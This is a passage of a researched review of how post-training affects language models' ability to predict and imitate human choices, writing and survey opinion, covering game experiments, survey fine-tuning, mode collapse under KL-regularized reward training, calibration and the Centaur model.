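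|---|---|---|
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |

Post-trained models beat base models at predicting people's choices by 4.1 to 1 on the one-shot games, leading in all 12 types, and by 2.2 to 1 on the lotteries. In the one-shot games, their predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, the textbook solution in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The average correlation with the equilibrium was 0.41 for post-trained models and 0.28 for base models. People's choices also followed it fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.62. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves predictions towards how people should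 behave, which helps when people do behave that way. The results also suggest that post-training did not simply destroy knowledge, since the post-trained models should then have lost everywhere.

The one-shot games, unlike the repeated ones, are also standard textbook material, so the training text probably discusses them at length. The scoring differed too. Shapira and colleagues compared predictions for the one-shot games with the share of people who made each choice, and predictions for the repeated games with single decisions. The first-round comparison avoids this difference in scoring, but in it only the lead in bargaining is clearly larger than chance would produce.

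*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that post-training consistently makes models' behaviour less similar to people's, across model families, sizes and training objectives, and that the gap is widening in newer generations even as base models improve. The one-shot results suggest that "consistently" is too strong, though the choice of tasks may explain the disagreement.

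### The filters and the choice of models

Shapira and colleagues counted only 235 of the 480 possible comparisons (120 pairs in each of four games). They left out a pair if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the permitted answers, or if both models had a correlation below 0.3. These rules are sensible, since a comparison between two useless predictors is mostly noise, but they make the result look more lopsided. Base models won 380 to 100 across all 480 comparisons, a ratio of 3.8 to 1, compared with 9.7 to 1 after the exclusions.

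The persuasion result depends most on the filters. With thresholds of 50% and 0.2, base models led by only 40 to 28, which could be chance (p = 0.09). In a few places, the paper's tables contradict its statement that base models won significantly at every threshold tested.

The reported overall significance (p < 10⁻⁴⁰) also assumes that the comparisons are independent, but 97 of the 235 involve models from one family, Qwen, and some post-trained models appear in more than one pair. The direction of the result still holds, but the p-value overstates the evidence for it. Counting wins also leaves out the size of the differences. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the median gap in correlation was 0.36 in bargaining but only 0.11 in the matrix games. Both gaps were larger than in small models, so there is no sign that they close with scale, at least up to 72 billion parameters.

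All the models in the pairs are open, because the comparison needs base versions and developers of closed models don't release them. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tested closed models too and found that the leading ones were very good at predicting individuals, while models trained on behavioural data did well at matching distributions of answers. Post-training therefore doesn't prevent a model from predicting individuals well, although the unreleased base versions might do better. Shapira and colleagues also had the models predict without reasoning about the players first. A post-trained model that reasoned first might notice that Bob had reason to be angry.

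### Writing like a person

Post-trained models also write less like people, at least on social media. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models reply to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. They trained a classifier to tell these replies from human ones, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

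When the prompt contained a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model. Base versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus were the hardest to detect. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was no more humanlike than smaller models. Emotional tone and toxicity were among the most persistent differences between models and people. This is plausible for models that developers have trained to be pleasant, but base models also differed from people in these respects.

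Describing the user to the model hardly lowered detection. Giving the model ten of the user's earlier replies lowered it by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by a further 2 to 10. Fine-tuning on users' replies made some post-trained models harder to detect but several base models easier to detect.

The prompts that made replies sound more human also made them less similar in meaning to what the user had written. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, median similarity fell from 0.34 to 0.28 on Bluesky, from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X. Pagan and colleagues then generated 20 replies to each post and picked one in two ways.

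| Reply chosen | Similarity on Bluesky | On Reddit | On X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with user description, no selection | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Closest in meaning to the real reply | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Most likely to pass as human | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The selection experiment doesn't quite support their conclusion that sounding human and keeping the meaning are competing goals. The two methods picked the same reply 5–10% of the time, and with 20 replies to choose from, they would agree 5% of the time by chance. If the goals conflicted, the methods should agree less often than chance, so in this test the two qualities look nearly unrelated. The drop caused by the prompts is better evidence of a conflict, but it is fairly small. Similarity to one real reply is also a harsh standard, because two people answering the same post would often write different things.

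### Matching public opinion

Surveys allow a more direct test of likeness, because the proportion of people who chose each answer is known. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how 22 groups of Americans, such as Southerners or people without a high school diploma, had answered. They measured error by the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability must move to turn the prediction into the real result, and how far it must move along the scale of answers. Confusing "very likely" with "somewhat likely" is therefore a smaller error than confusing it with "very unlikely".

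They also fine-tuned models on 3,229 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and tested them on questions left out of training. The second test in the table uses the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

| Prediction by | Error on other Pew questions | Error on General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 0.173 | 0.206 |
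| Llama 2 7B, post-trained | 0.308 | 0.383 |
| Base, after training on surveys | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Post-trained, after training on surveys | 0.109 | 0.148 |
| A resample of the real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The post-trained model predicted public opinion much less accurately than an even spread of probability across the options would have. The base model was barely more accurate than an even spread, so it had little accuracy to lose, though a different prompt might have elicited more. Most of the post-trained model's error came from putting a high probability on a single option, often "A". Larger base models were more accurate, with an error of 0.138 for Llama 3 70B on the Pew questions.

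Training on surveys almost removed the difference between the base and post-trained models on the Pew questions, but the post-trained model still had about a fifth more error on the other survey. After training, the base model also adjusted its answers to the group named in the prompt, which it had not done before, and it did so even for groups absent from the training data.

### Why reward training narrows the answers

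A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer can't match a divided population. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that reward training with a KL penalty often aims at exactly this kind of model. For two answers y₁ and y₂, the formula for ideal training gives

new odds = old odds × exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β ),

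where r is the reward and β the price of moving away from the original model. A small difference in reward becomes a very large difference in probability when β is small.

Suppose 60% of people would accept an offer, the original model matches this, and the reward for "accept" is only 0.01 higher.

| β | Probability of "accept" after training |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62% |
| 0.01 | 80% |
| 0.001 | 99.997% |

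GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. A very slight preference among raters can therefore almost eliminate an answer that 40% of people would give, even if training works perfectly.

When the rewards are equal, ideal training leaves the odds unchanged, but in practice variety can still fall. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a small model equally for writing "1" or "2", and under ordinary training all but one of the runs settled on a single number, usually "1", which was more likely at the start. The formula alone doesn't explain this unless the starting odds were extreme, and chance events during training probably contributed. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the loss of variety to the goal of maximising average reward itself, and argues that too little exploration or too weak a penalty doesn't fully explain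 it.

However, variety doesn't fall on every measure. When GX-Chen and colleagues used a standard method to train a small chat model on creative requests, its answers became less varied in meaning (from 0.220 to 0.192) but more varied in wording (from 0.413 to 0.514). The number of clearly different answers barely changed.

Their remedy raises the reward for good answers that the original model rarely gives, so that training pushes the model to give all good answers equal probability. With this change, many runs produced "1" and "2" about equally often. This restores variety but doesn't make the model match people. If 60% of people accept and 40% reject, a model that gives each answer 50% is still wrong, and one that gave equal weight to every defensible opinion would predict an election poorly. To match people, training has to use the actual proportions, which Suh and colleagues supplied.

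The same narrowing can damage calibration. If a model assigns an answer a probability of 60% and is right 60% of the time, raising that probability to 99.997% makes the model overconfident without making it more accurate. In 2023, OpenAI found that post-training made GPT-4 noticeably less well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Shapira and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2023 in which calibration also got worse during post-training. The Llama 2 result on surveys looks like the same fault. All these models are old, so this evidence doesn't show how well calibrated current models are.

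Overconfidence also can't fully explain the bargaining results. Exaggerated probabilities would lower a correlation somewhat, but they would not turn it negative.

### Training on human choices

Developers can also train a model to behave more like people. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on 10.7 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. The fine-tuning added only 0.15% as many weights as the original model had and took about five days on a single processor.

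Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants for testing. On these participants' choices, the average log-loss was 0.58 nats for the original Llama and 0.44 for Centaur, equivalent to typical probabilities of 56% and 64% for the actual choice. Specialised models from psychology, each built for one kind of experiment, averaged 0.56, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. Centaur also predicted choices better than Llama in experiments unlike those it was trained on. For example, its log-loss was 0.42 compared with Llama's 0.62 on a gambling task with three options, and 1.65 compared with 1.92 on logic problems.

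Centaur also reproduced some of the variety among people. In one learning task, some people plan ahead, others repeat whatever was rewarded last time, and many combine the two. Simulated runs of Centaur showed all three patterns. Its scores on standard tests of ability stayed stable, and some improved, so in this case steering made a model more like people without an evident loss of performance.

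*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical objections to treating Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of the mind. Matching people's choices doesn't establish that a model reaches them the way people do, but a researcher who only wants to forecast choices doesn't need to establish that.

Centaur started from a pretrained model, so it isn't evidence that an assistant can regain lost human likeness. The survey results from Suh and colleagues are better evidence, because one of their models started from a post-trained version and recovered most of the difference. A fine-tuning experiment in *BehaviorBench* also suggests that one model can both predict individuals accurately and match the distribution of a population's answers.

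An assistant does not usually need to behave like an average person. Advice on a negotiation is usually better when it isn't spiteful, and the narrower range of answers that ruins a simulated survey does no harm when a question has one right answer. But assistants also have to predict people. A user who asks whether a landlord will accept a low offer needs to know that the landlord may take offence and refuse to deal. An assistant could be conciliatory itself and still give that warning, but in experiments by Shapira and colleagues, asking post-trained models to predict a human participant did not close the gap with base models.
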